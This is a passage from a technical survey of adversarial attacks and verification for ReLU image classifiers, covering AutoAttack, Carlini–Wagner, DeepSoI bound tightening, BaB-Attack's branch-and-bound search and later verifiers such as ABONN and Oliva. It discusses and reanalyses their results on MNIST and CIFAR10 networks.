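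This makes certified bounds more trustworthy but does not lower attack bounds. The relevant proposal for lowering them is still one that Wu and colleagues listed as future work in 2022, which was to use DeepSoI as a standalone attack instead of starting from bounds that AutoAttack had found.

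## The test against AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner bounds

Wu and colleagues tried to lower 120 attack bounds, one for each of 40 images on each of three digit classifiers. The starting bounds came from AutoAttack. The verifier, using DeepSoI within its complete search, then searched for adversarial examples at smaller and smaller radii. It lowered 64 of the 120, with a median reduction of 22%. The significance of this result depends on how tight the starting bounds were, which in turn depends on how AutoAttack works and how Wu and colleagues used it to measure distances.

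### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers kept overestimating how robust new defences were by testing them with badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size that the user must choose. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. This lets it explore the ball with large steps before refining the best point with smaller ones.

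The two versions maximise different losses. One uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack stops moving. A network can cause this simply by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The other version uses the difference-of-logits ratio,

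DLR = −f / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where f is the margin and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of it that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR10 defence, 79.67% of the test images survived the cross-entropy version and only 41.16% survived the targeted one.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, then moves towards that approximation while staying close to the original input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified.

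This variety matters because each attack fails badly on some networks. On a defence that obscures its gradients, FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack was also the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. Wu and colleagues' three networks also classify MNIST digits, so AutoAttack's gradient methods may have been at a disadvantage there.

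AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for any new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### From a fixed radius to a distance

AutoAttack takes a radius ε as input and either finds an adversarial example within it or fails. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) calls these fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB when run on its own, instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so their output is already an attack bound.

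The Carlini–Wagner attack is an older minimum-norm method. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a loss that penalises correct classification. The attack has to search for a good value of c, because if c is too small it stays near the original input and never changes the decision, and if c is too large it uses a needlessly large perturbation. The l∞ version penalises only those coordinates that have moved by more than a threshold. Each time it succeeds, it lowers the threshold and continues from the point it has reached.

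Wu and colleagues used a binary search to obtain a distance from AutoAttack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.3. It runs AutoAttack at the midpoint, keeps the lower half of the interval after a success and the upper half after a failure, and stops when the interval is shorter than 0.001, which takes nine runs. If ε* is 0.08 and the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists, the first run succeeds at 0.15, the second fails at 0.075, and the search ends with a bound of about 0.0803.

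The procedure assumes that if an attack fails at a given radius, no adversarial example exists within that radius. Suppose AutoAttack fails at 0.15, although an adversarial example exists at 0.08. The search then moves to the interval from 0.15 to 0.3 and never tests a smaller radius. Even if the other eight runs all succeed, the reported bound is 0.1506, an attack excess of 1.88. AutoAttack might have succeeded at 0.1, since APGD's step sizes scale with the radius and a run in a smaller ball follows a different path.

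### Lowering the bound 2% at a time

Wu and colleagues fix the target as the wrong label given to the last adversarial example that AutoAttack found. They reduce the radius by 2% and use the verifier to check whether any input within it gives the target a score at least as high as the correct label's. If the verifier finds one, they reduce the radius by another 2% and repeat the check. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such input exists, or after 30 minutes. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether this limit applies to each check or to the whole loop.

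On the one-input network from the earlier sections, the attack reported a bound of 1.3, and ε* is 1. The first cut gives a radius of 1.274, where the verifier finds a counterexample. After 12 cuts the radius is 1.3 × 0.98¹² ≈ 1.020, and a counterexample still exists. The 13th cut gives 0.9997, where splitting on either ReLU completes a proof, as it did at radius 0.8. The loop lowers the attack bound from 1.3 to 1.020 and raises the certified bound from 2/3 to 0.9997. The visible gap falls from 1.95 to 1.02.

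The search could be faster if it continued from each counterexample's measured distance instead of taking fixed 2% steps. At radius 1.274, every x from 1 to 1.274 is a real counterexample with an SoI of 0, and a linear-programming solver typically returns one end of such a segment. If it returned x = 1, measuring that input's distance would give the optimal bound after one query. Using the measured distance would never require more queries than ignoring it, as long as the solver returned the same points.

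### Results on 120 bounds

The three networks have two, four and six hidden layers of 256 units each, for totals of 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLUs. For each network, Wu and colleagues took the first 40 test images it classified correctly. They repeated the experiment with Carlini–Wagner bounds as the starting point.

| Starting attack | Bounds lowered | Median reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
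| AutoAttack with binary search | 53.3% | 22% | 58% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.2% | 6% | 14% |

The mean reduction for AutoAttack was 26.3%. The averages presumably cover only the bounds that fell. If so, the mean over all 120 is about 14%.

Each reduction gives a lower limit on the attack excess of the starting bound. If the verifier lowers a bound by a fraction r, the new bound is still at least ε*, so the old one was at least 1/(1 − r) times ε*. For AutoAttack, the median reduction implies an excess of at least 1.28, and the largest implies at least 2.38. For Carlini–Wagner, the figures are 1.06 and 1.16. The true excess could be larger, because the loop may have run out of time before it reached ε*.

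These results are direct evidence that a strong attack can overestimate the minimum perturbation by a factor of two on a small network. They are harder to reconcile with another result from Croce and Hein. On an MNIST network trained for certification, 93.96% of the test images survived AutoAttack at radius 0.3, and a verifier had proved 93.32% of all test images robust. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images.

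This is partly because accuracy at one radius is not very sensitive to attack excess. Suppose an attack always finds perturbations 20% larger than necessary. At radius 0.3 it misses only the images whose ε* lies between 0.25 and 0.3, so if few images fall in that range, the measured accuracy is almost exact. Measured distances would be 20% too large on every image. The two networks' training also differs, and training for certification may make a network easier to attack optimally.

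### The 56 bounds that did not fall

The loop left 56 AutoAttack bounds unchanged. For each, the first query, at 98% of the starting bound, ended in either a proof or a timeout. A proof would mean that AutoAttack had come within about 2% of the smallest perturbation for that target label, while a timeout would not show whether it had. Wu and colleagues do not report how many cases ended each way.

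Timeouts were probably common. In the main benchmark, DeepSoI solved little more than a third of the queries on the two larger digit networks with an hour per query. The share of bounds that could be lowered may therefore be well above 53.3%. Stopping at the first timeout also loses information, because a smaller radius gives tighter triangle relaxations and the verifier might have solved the query there.

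Each proof here covers only one target label. Suppose AutoAttack's last example for an image of a 2 is labeled 7 and lies at distance 0.10, and the verifier proves that the network labels no input within 0.098 of the image as a 7. The nearest input that the network labels 3 could still be at distance 0.06. A certified bound for the image would require a proof for each of the nine wrong labels. The lowered attack bounds still hold, because any wrong label makes an example adversarial.

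### What lowered the other 64

The experiment compares a complete procedure with an attack, so it does not isolate the contribution of the SoI. Steps of the search other than minimising the SoI could also have led to a counterexample, and a MIP solver in the same loop might have lowered many of the same bounds. The SoI plausibly contributed a lot, since minimising it helped most on satisfiable queries in Wu and colleagues' main benchmark, but they did not run the tightening loop without it.

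The verifier also had much more computing time than AutoAttack. In each AutoAttack run, APGD makes one pass with the cross-entropy loss and nine targeted passes, and FAB makes nine more. Each pass has 100 iterations, so the nine runs in the binary search take at most about 17,000 gradient iterations, plus 45,000 queries from Square Attack. One evaluation of the largest network needs about half a million multiplications, so the search probably takes a processor about a minute. The verifier had 30 minutes and started from AutoAttack's answer.

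It is not clear how much AutoAttack would gain from more time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps per attack instead of 100 and leaves out FAB, yet its accuracies are only about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. This suggests that longer runs of the same attacks add little, but a different mix of attacks can add more. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever attack gives the most improvement per extra iteration. The ensemble beat the best known evaluation on 29 of 45 RobustBench defences. Some of the improvement that Wu and colleagues found may therefore have been possible with a better attack and no verifier.

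The binary search could account for another part. It stops only after AutoAttack has failed at a radius less than 0.001 below the reported bound (unless the bound itself is below 0.001). If the starting bound is above 0.05, a reduction of 2% or more exceeds 0.001 and so proves that AutoAttack missed an adversarial example inside a ball it had searched. It might still have found one at a smaller radius, but the binary search never reran it there after the miss. In the earlier example, with ε* = 0.08 and a miss at 0.15, a perfect verifier could lower the bound by 47%, and a second AutoAttack run at 0.1 might have achieved much of that reduction.

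One could separate these explanations by rerunning AutoAttack at the final radius for each of the 64 cases, with several random seeds and a total of 30 minutes per case. If it succeeded, the earlier failure would be due to the binary search or the budget. If it failed repeatedly where the verifier had found an example, the case for searching the relaxation would be much stronger.

### Why Carlini–Wagner bounds fell less

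Carlini–Wagner bounds fell more often than AutoAttack bounds but by much smaller amounts. One explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack ends slightly above the minimum on most images, while AutoAttack with binary search ends either very close to it or far above it. A single false failure in the binary search would produce this split. Carlini–Wagner is less affected by such failures because it works downwards from an adversarial example it has already found, so a failure late in the search loses only the last improvement.

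The time limit could also explain the small reductions. If a Carlini–Wagner bound is too high, the verifier starts with a larger ball and looser triangles, and it may time out after a few cuts. The reductions would then be small because of the verifier's limits, even if the attack excess were large. Deciding between these explanations requires the starting bounds for both attacks on the same images, but Wu and colleagues do not report the Carlini–Wagner bounds.

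The samples may not match either. No whole number of cases out of 120 gives 85.2%, although 98 out of 115 does. Perhaps the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example for a few images. Either way, how far a verifier can lower an attack bound seems to depend heavily on the attack that produced it, so the median of 22% applies to one combination of attack and wrapper.

### Other minimum-norm attacks

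Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR10 and four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. To measure distances with fixed-budget attacks, they used a search similar to Wu and colleagues'. The search starts at a radius of 1/255, doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success until it has bracketed the smallest successful radius, and then bisects.

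They score each attack by its "optimality". For every image they take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, then plot the share of images still classified correctly as the radius grows. An attack that matches this curve scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within the range scores 0%. APGD with the radius search led the l∞ ranking on CIFAR10, scoring 97.6% when targeted and 97.5% when untargeted. A search over fixed radii can therefore compete with attacks designed to minimise distance, which makes it less likely that the binary search alone explains Wu and colleagues' results.

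A high score can still correspond to distances that are noticeably too large. For example, if a network has a clean accuracy of 100% and the best known distances have a maximum of 1 and an average of 0.2, a score of 97.6% corresponds to an average distance of 1 − 0.976 × 0.8 ≈ 0.219, which is almost 10% too large. The scores also use only the best attack for each image as the reference, so they don't change if every attack misses the same nearby example.

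The minimum-norm attacks were less consistent than APGD. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) adjusts the radius during the attack, shrinking it when the current point is adversarial and enlarging it otherwise. On three defended CIFAR10 networks, the original implementations had these l∞ scores:

| Attack | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
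| APGD with radius search | 97.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| FAB | 95.4% | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| FMN | 80.0% | 95.1% | 81.1% |

FAB's sharp drop in performance on the last network matches Croce and Hein's result for the same type of defence. Replacing AutoAttack with a single minimum-norm attack would therefore not guarantee better starting bounds. No attack in the comparison reached 100% overall, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can improve an evaluation. A stricter test of the relaxation search would run several attacks on each image and start from the smallest bound they found.

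The Carlini–Wagner attack was among the worst in the l∞ ranking on CIFAR10, with a score of 62.5%, and it found adversarial examples for only 86.2% of the images. This seems to contradict the small reductions in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but the attack may be much better on a small digit network with its usual budget than on CIFAR10 with the smaller budget Cinà and colleagues used. Most implementations run 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c, while Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes.

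Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet in the l∞ norm, the original APGD code, which used the cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored 97%. A verifier's measured improvement over APGD could therefore vary widely depending on which version is the baseline.

### A search in one dimension

The traffic-sign queries in Wu and colleagues' main benchmark also check whether a verifier can improve on the smallest perturbation found by testing, but the verifier searches only over ε, the amount of artificial haze. The haze replaces an image I with (1 − ε)I + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. An earlier method had tested each image and recorded ε₀, the smallest value at which it saw the network make a mistake. Wu and colleagues asked the verifier whether any value up to 0.99ε₀ also caused a mistake.

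Some of these queries were satisfiable and others were not. When Wu and colleagues chose upper limits further below ε₀, the queries tended to become unsatisfiable and easy to prove. They conclude that the test-based method often finds examples close to the minimum, and suggest this is because the perturbation has so few dimensions.

The room for lowering an attack bound probably depends much more on the number of independent input changes than on the number of neurons. A hundred evenly spaced values of ε cover the range from 0 to 1 in steps of about 0.01, so checking them could miss only a very narrow band of errors. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even two values per pixel give about 10²³⁶ combinations. Network size does not explain the difference between the traffic-sign and digit results, since the larger traffic-sign network has 2,784 ReLUs, more than any of the three digit networks.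 The comparison is not controlled, however, because the networks and images also differ.

### Repeating the test with current tools

AutoAttack is still the usual reference point, so improving on its bounds would matter. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable robustness evaluation to date, and according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) it remains RobustBench's standard tool. Researchers mostly use it at fixed radii. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks at several l∞ radii on 1,024 images per model, which gives the share of images that survive at each radius without a separate search for each image.

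Other attacks match or outperform AutoAttack in some settings. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard but says that LAFEAT, a single attack that uses the network's internal features, can outperform the ensemble. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the BETA attack matches AutoAttack's robustness estimates without multiple restarts. A new experiment could add such attacks to the starting ensemble, which would probably leave the verifier less room to tighten the bounds than Wu and colleagues found.

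Much of the material needed to repeat the test is public. *Artifact for Paper Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) is a 3.5 GB archive with instructions for replicating the paper's results. A new run could record the starting bound, the final bound and the reason for stopping in each case, and repeat the loop without the SoI.

Reusing work between queries could also make the tightening loop faster. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifiers usually solve closely related queries independently and explore the same infeasible regions each time. Their method carries learned conflicts, combinations of choices that cannot occur together, from one query to the next. This suits the tightening loop well because a combination of ReLU activations that is impossible everywhere in a ball is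 also impossible in any smaller ball around the same input. If the target label stays the same, every conflict the verifier learns at one radius therefore remains valid after the next 2% cut.

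## Searching activation patterns by branch and bound

DeepSoI puts an activation pattern into the objective of a linear program and changes one label at a time. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) puts the pattern into the constraints instead. Its attack, BaB-Attack, fixes the states of some ReLUs, computes a relaxed lower bound on the margin over all remaining patterns, and uses that bound to choose where to search next. The attack is designed for hard instances, where strong attacks find no adversarial example but a strong verifier cannot prove robustness at the chosen radius. It found adversarial examples for 88 of 3,200 such instances.

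### The attack as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the attack at a fixed radius as a MIP, using the 0/1 variable δ from the first section for each ReLU. The program minimises the margin f under these constraints:

- x lies in the l∞ ball of radius ε
- every ReLU input z, and f itself, equals a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant
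- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ) for every ReLU
- δ is 0 (inactive) or 1 (active) for every ReLU

Fixing every δ leaves a linear program, as in Sälzer and Lange's proof. Each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs 0, so f is a single linear function of the pixels. The conditions on the sign of each z restrict the ball to the region where the network has this pattern, and the program finds the exact minimum of f there. On the one-input network at ε = 1.3, the pattern with both ReLUs active covers the inputs from 0 to 1.3, where f = 1 − x, and the program returns x = 1.3 with a margin of −0.3.

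Conversely, running the network on any input and noting the sign of each z gives that input's activation pattern, so even a failed gradient attack provides information about patterns.

Dividing the input box instead of the patterns works well when a network has few inputs. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, Bunel and colleagues solved 98.4% of 188 queries within an hour by repeatedly halving the range of one input, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Splitting on ReLUs scales better to image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, because halving the range of one pixel usually changes very little.

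A general MIP solver could in principle search every activation pattern and return the global minimum, but it is slow, partly because it ignores the network's layered structure and does not use near misses from gradient attacks. It also runs mostly on CPUs, while the bounding methods in modern verifiers run on GPUs.

### Bounding part of a pattern

Let S be a set of decisions such as "ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive", and let LB(S) be a lower bound on f over the region where those decisions hold. The search computes LB(S) by fixing δ for the ReLUs in S and using the triangle relaxation for the rest. If LB(S) is positive, the region contains no adversarial example, so the search can discard every pattern in it.

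A linear program could compute this bound, but BaB-Attack uses bound propagation from the verifier α,β-CROWN. This method consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of regions in parallel. It works backwards from the output and replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line. In the one-input network, f = 1 − 3h1 + 2h2. Since h1 has a negative weight, the method replaces it with the upper side of its triangle, (x + ε)/2. Since h2 has a positive weight, the method replaces it with a line that stays below the ReLU, αx, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. This gives

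f ≥ 1 − 1.5ε + (2α − 1.5)x

for every x in the ball. The right-hand side is smallest at one end of the interval, so the lower bound is

1 − 1.5ε − |2α − 1.5|ε.

Slopes of 0 and 1 give the two DeepPoly bounds from the first section, 1 − 3ε and 1 − 2ε. A slope of 0.75 gives 1 − 1.5ε, which matches the bound from the linear program over the triangles. α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes by gradient steps (up to 100 in BaB-Attack) and uses a second set of parameters, β, to account for the ReLUs that the search has fixed.

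At ε = 1.3, the bound with no ReLU fixed is −0.95. Fixing the first ReLU as inactive raises the bound to 1, so the search can discard that half. Fixing it as active gives −0.3, which is the true minimum. Splitting on the second ReLU while keeping the old triangles leaves both bounds at −0.95, because the spurious point x = 0, h1 = 0.65, h2 = 0 is allowed on both sides of the split. Recomputing l and u after the split fixes this, because the two units share an input. Bunel and colleagues found that rebuilding the relaxation for each smaller region gives much tighter bounds, especially in deep networks, but the time it takes may outweigh the benefit.

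### Search order in verifiers

Branch and bound keeps a list of open regions and must choose which to split next. According to Bunel and colleagues, several early verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, picked regions in no particular order. Bunel and colleagues' own versions pick the region with the lowest bound, which Zhang and colleagues describe as typical of verifiers.

Splitting the region with the worst bound first makes sense for a proof, because the bound for the whole ball is the lowest bound among the open regions and cannot rise until the search splits that region. But this rule can be very slow to reach a complete activation pattern. Suppose the bound starts at −5 and every split raises it by 0.1 on both sides. The least divided regions then always have the lowest bound, so the search splits every region at one depth before going deeper. It needs 524,288 splits to create its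 first region with 20 fixed ReLUs, while a search that went straight down would need 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual order gives a wide, shallow tree that is unsuitable for finding adversarial examples, since a real input is guaranteed only at the bottom, where every ReLU is fixed.

A verifier can still find a counterexample higher in the search tree, while some ReLUs are undecided. Bunel and colleagues run the real network on the input from each relaxed solution, or on random points in the region, and stop if the margin is negative. The input from a relaxed solution is probably less likely to be adversarial for the real network when more ReLUs are undecided.

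### Sampling regions with a beam search

BaB-Attack uses a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of regions at each depth and so goes down the tree quickly. Each round splits every kept region D levels further, into 2^D smaller regions, and computes all their bounds in large batches on the GPU. It then samples K regions to carry into the next round. Regions with a positive bound have no chance of selection, and each of the others has a probability proportional to

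exp(−T·LB(S)).

Zhang and colleagues choose K to fill the GPU's memory and set D = 8, so each region produces 256 smaller ones. They set T = 0.1, which makes the preference for low bounds fairly mild. A region with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as one with a bound of −1.

The sampling rule is a heuristic, because a very negative bound may mean that the region contains adversarial examples or only that the relaxation is loose there. Comparing regions at the same depth probably helps, since they have the same number of fixed ReLUs, but it does not remove the ambiguity. For example, splitting the one-input network on its second ReLU with the old triangles gives two regions that both score −0.95, but only one of them contains adversarial inputs.

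BaB-Attack passes some of the selected regions to Gurobi as smaller MIPs, so the beam doesn't have to reach the bottom of the tree. Each MIP fixes the decisions made so far and leaves the rest to the solver, with a time limit of 30 seconds to 6 minutes depending on the network. Because the search skips some regions, failing to find an adversarial example does not prove robustness. Returning to those regions could make the search complete, but Zhang and colleagues do not attempt this because it would often take far too long.

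### Using near misses

While the beam search runs on the GPU, a parallel search on CPUs starts from inputs in the ball that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin. BaB-Attack fills a pool with these inputs using a version of PGD that chooses its starting points to make the network's outputs as varied as possible. It later adds inputs that the verifier and the small MIPs produce, and keeps the candidates with the smallest margins and distinct activation patterns.

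These candidates have the opposite problem to DeepSoI's intermediate points. They satisfy every ReLU because they are real inputs, but f is still positive.

The pool guides the beam search through a technique called diving, which fixes many variables at once without exploring the alternatives. For each ReLU, BaB-Attack computes the share of candidates that put it in its most common state, which is 0.9 if nine out of ten make it active. When the share reaches a threshold, BaB-Attack fixes the ReLU in that state in the small MIPs. A lower threshold fixes more ReLUs, which makes the MIPs easier to solve but may exclude every adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 1, so diving fixes only the ReLUs on which all the candidates agree.

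Large neighbourhood search takes one promising candidate, frees the ReLUs whose states differ across the candidate pool, fixes the others in that candidate's states, and uses the MIP solver to find the lowest margin. Suppose a network has 500 undecided ReLUs and the candidates differ on 30. The solver then has at most 2³⁰ patterns to consider instead of 2⁵⁰⁰, and it can change all 30 states together. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum even when a much lower one is only a few ReLU changes away. Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from the candidates did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

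The starting candidate always satisfies the constraints of its own neighbourhood, so an optimal solution is never worse than the candidate. If the solution still isn't adversarial, it goes into the pool for another round.

The paper's appendix gives a disagreement threshold of 0, which would free every ReLU if applied as written. The intended rule is presumably to free a ReLU when at least one candidate differs from the others. If so, diving and neighbourhood search would fix the same ReLUs in the same states whenever they use the same pool, and the only difference is that diving also adds the beam's decisions.

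### Results on 3,200 hard instances

Zhang and colleagues began with all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. They ran two versions of PGD that target each wrong class, both with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and then AutoAttack. They gave the surviving images to α,β-CROWN, and the ones it could not prove robust were the hard instances.

Two of the networks had been trained for certification and had only one hard instance between them, so Zhang and colleagues dropped them from the comparison. They ran BaB-Attack and the plain MIP on the other six, with a limit of one hour per image. The times in brackets are averages over each method's successes.

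| Network | Radius | Hard instances | MIP solver | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C (CIFAR10) | 2/255 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D (CIFAR10) | 2/255 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E (CIFAR10) | 2/255 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F (CIFAR10) | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |
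| Total | | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

The MIP solver was a reasonably strong baseline. It used the same eight processor cores as BaB-Attack and had tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN, whereas the original implementation by Tjeng and colleagues used quite weak ones. BaB-Attack also had a GPU, so the difference in time is partly due to hardware. On the smallest network, the two methods found the same number of adversarial examples and BaB-Attack was less than twice as fast. On the other five, it was 9 to 18 times as fast, although the average times cover different images wherever the two methods had different numbers of successes.

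Zhang and colleagues tried six more attacks of the usual kind on the same 3,200 instances, and together these succeeded at most 11 times. The six included FAB and Square Attack with more steps or restarts than in AutoAttack, and a setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute. Seven of the successes came from Square Attack on the two MNIST networks, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that it does particularly well on MNIST.

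The new examples barely changed the measured robustness of most networks. On network A, the verifier had proved 81.71% of all test images robust, and 82.18% survived the original attacks. BaB-Attack lowered the surviving share to 81.98%, which closed more than 40% of the 0.47-point gap. On network F, the verifier had proved 9.00% of images robust, and BaB-Attack lowered the surviving share from 21.07% to 20.81%.

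For images that no attack could break, Zhang and colleagues compared the smallest margin each attack reached. On the four networks they plotted, BaB-Attack's margins were noticeably smaller than those from AutoAttack and the two PGD versions. This is evidence that BaB-Attack minimises the margin better, but a small positive margin does not mean that the ball contains an adversarial example.

### What each part contributed

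Zhang and colleagues also ran BaB-Attack with some of its parts removed. On network A they used only 20 instances, the number the full method had solved, so the full method's perfect score there is unsurprising.

| Version | Network A (of 20) | Network B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by LB(S) | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
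| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All three | 20 | 32 |

The relaxed bounds doubled the number of successes on network A. On network B they added only two, which could be chance because the search is random. Most of the gain on that network came from neighbourhood search, which raised the total from 6 to 31. Diving added four examples to the guided beam search, but only one when neighbourhood search was also running.

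Neighbourhood search chooses regions where gradient attacks nearly succeeded, rather than choosing them from relaxed bounds. On network B these near misses were the more useful guide, though the MIP solver still uses relaxations inside each small problem. No version used neighbourhood search without the beam, so the experiment does not show how much the beam still contributed.

### Comparison with the DeepSoI reductions

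BaB-Attack succeeded on 2.75% of its instances, while Wu and colleagues lowered 53.3% of their AutoAttack bounds, by a median of 22%. These results are compatible because the first measures how often an attack succeeded and the second measures how often a bound was lowered.

Wu and colleagues measured a change in distance, while BaB-Attack's score is the number of new successes at one radius. For example, lowering an attack bound from 0.20 to 0.15 is a 25% reduction, but it adds a success only if the test radius lies between those two distances.

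The starting attacks also differed greatly in strength. A default AutoAttack run uses about 1,900 gradient iterations, plus Square Attack's queries. Each PGD version run before BaB-Attack took 500,000 steps, even if its restarts were divided among the wrong classes. Wu and colleagues also did not select their images for difficulty, whereas on network A, attacks and the verifier had already settled 9,747 of the 9,794 correctly classified images before BaB-Attack began.

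Many of the hard instances may have no adversarial example within the radius. The 2.75% is therefore a lower limit on the share that have one, and gives little indication of how many BaB-Attack missed. If only 100 of the 3,200 instances had an adversarial example, BaB-Attack would have found 88% of them.

For the 88 successes, ε* is at most the test radius, and the earlier attacks had found nothing within that radius. The attack excess was therefore above 1, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far above. BaB-Attack would not give that figure directly, because it minimises the margin and so tends to return inputs at the edge of the ball, such as x = 1.3 on the one-input network. Running it at successively smaller radii, as Wu and colleagues did with their verifier, would make the results easier to compare.

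### Later work on search order

Zhang and colleagues built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN. More recent researchers have changed the search order within a complete verifier, so that it finds counterexamples sooner but can still finish a proof. ABONN, a verifier that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, gives each open region the score

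λ·(depth/N) + (1 − λ)·(LB/LB_min),

where N is the number of ReLUs, LB_min is presumably the lowest bound so far, and λ = 0.5. Depth counts in a region's favour because each split removes some looseness, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. ABONN walks down the tree from the top by Monte Carlo tree search. At each split it compares the best scores on the two sides, adds a bonus for the side it has explored less, and follows the higher total.

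Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It solved 397, compared with 230 for the same verifier with a breadth-first search and 249 for α,β-CROWN. Its advantage over breadth-first search came entirely from the CIFAR10 networks, where it solved 248 of 336 problems, compared with 76. On the MNIST networks it solved slightly fewer, 149 against 154. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because α,β-CROWN is built for GPUs and the test machine apparently had none.

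*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, introduced a verifier named Oliva that uses the same score. Its greedy version always splits the region with the highest score, while its simulated annealing version sometimes picks a side at random, less often as the search goes on. Of 690 problems, the greedy version solved 539, the annealing version 510, and breadth-first search 276. The median speed-up over breadth-first search was about 2.2 times, and the largest was 81 times.

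Oliva's gains came mainly from problems with a counterexample. When the property holds, a verifier has to cover every region regardless of the order in which it searches them, and Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search.

These results complicate the case against the usual order. The depth term is tiny on networks with thousands of ReLUs. With 4,852 ReLUs, ten extra levels add about 0.001 to a score that can range up to 1. Oliva's greedy version therefore comes very close to splitting the worst bound first, and at λ = 0 it does exactly that. In a test on 25 problems, its average speed-up over breadth-first search was between 3.4 and 4.7 for all values of λ from 0 to 1. Splitting the worst bound first can evidently find counterexamples well before breadth-first search. It builds a wide, shallow tree when splits raise the bounds evenly, but it can go deep when one branch's bound stays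 well below the rest.

Neither ABONN's tests nor Oliva's show that a new search order finds examples that strong attacks miss. The researchers chose problems that a verifier could not settle without splitting, but do not report removing those that PGD or AutoAttack could break. Some indirect evidence suggests that the problems were not trivial for attacks. NeuralSAT, another verifier in the Oliva comparison, runs a quick random attack before its main search and solved only 343 of the 690 problems.

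Randomness may help on the hardest cases. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared Oliva's annealing version with ABONN on 34 problems that have counterexamples. On many of the problems that took over 300 seconds, ABONN found no counterexample, but repeated runs of Oliva with different random seeds did. On one problem, ABONN still failed when allowed to run past the time limit. The repeated runs gave Oliva extra computing time, so the comparison favours it somewhat, but random restarts are easy to run in parallel.

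## Turning a relaxed solution into a real input

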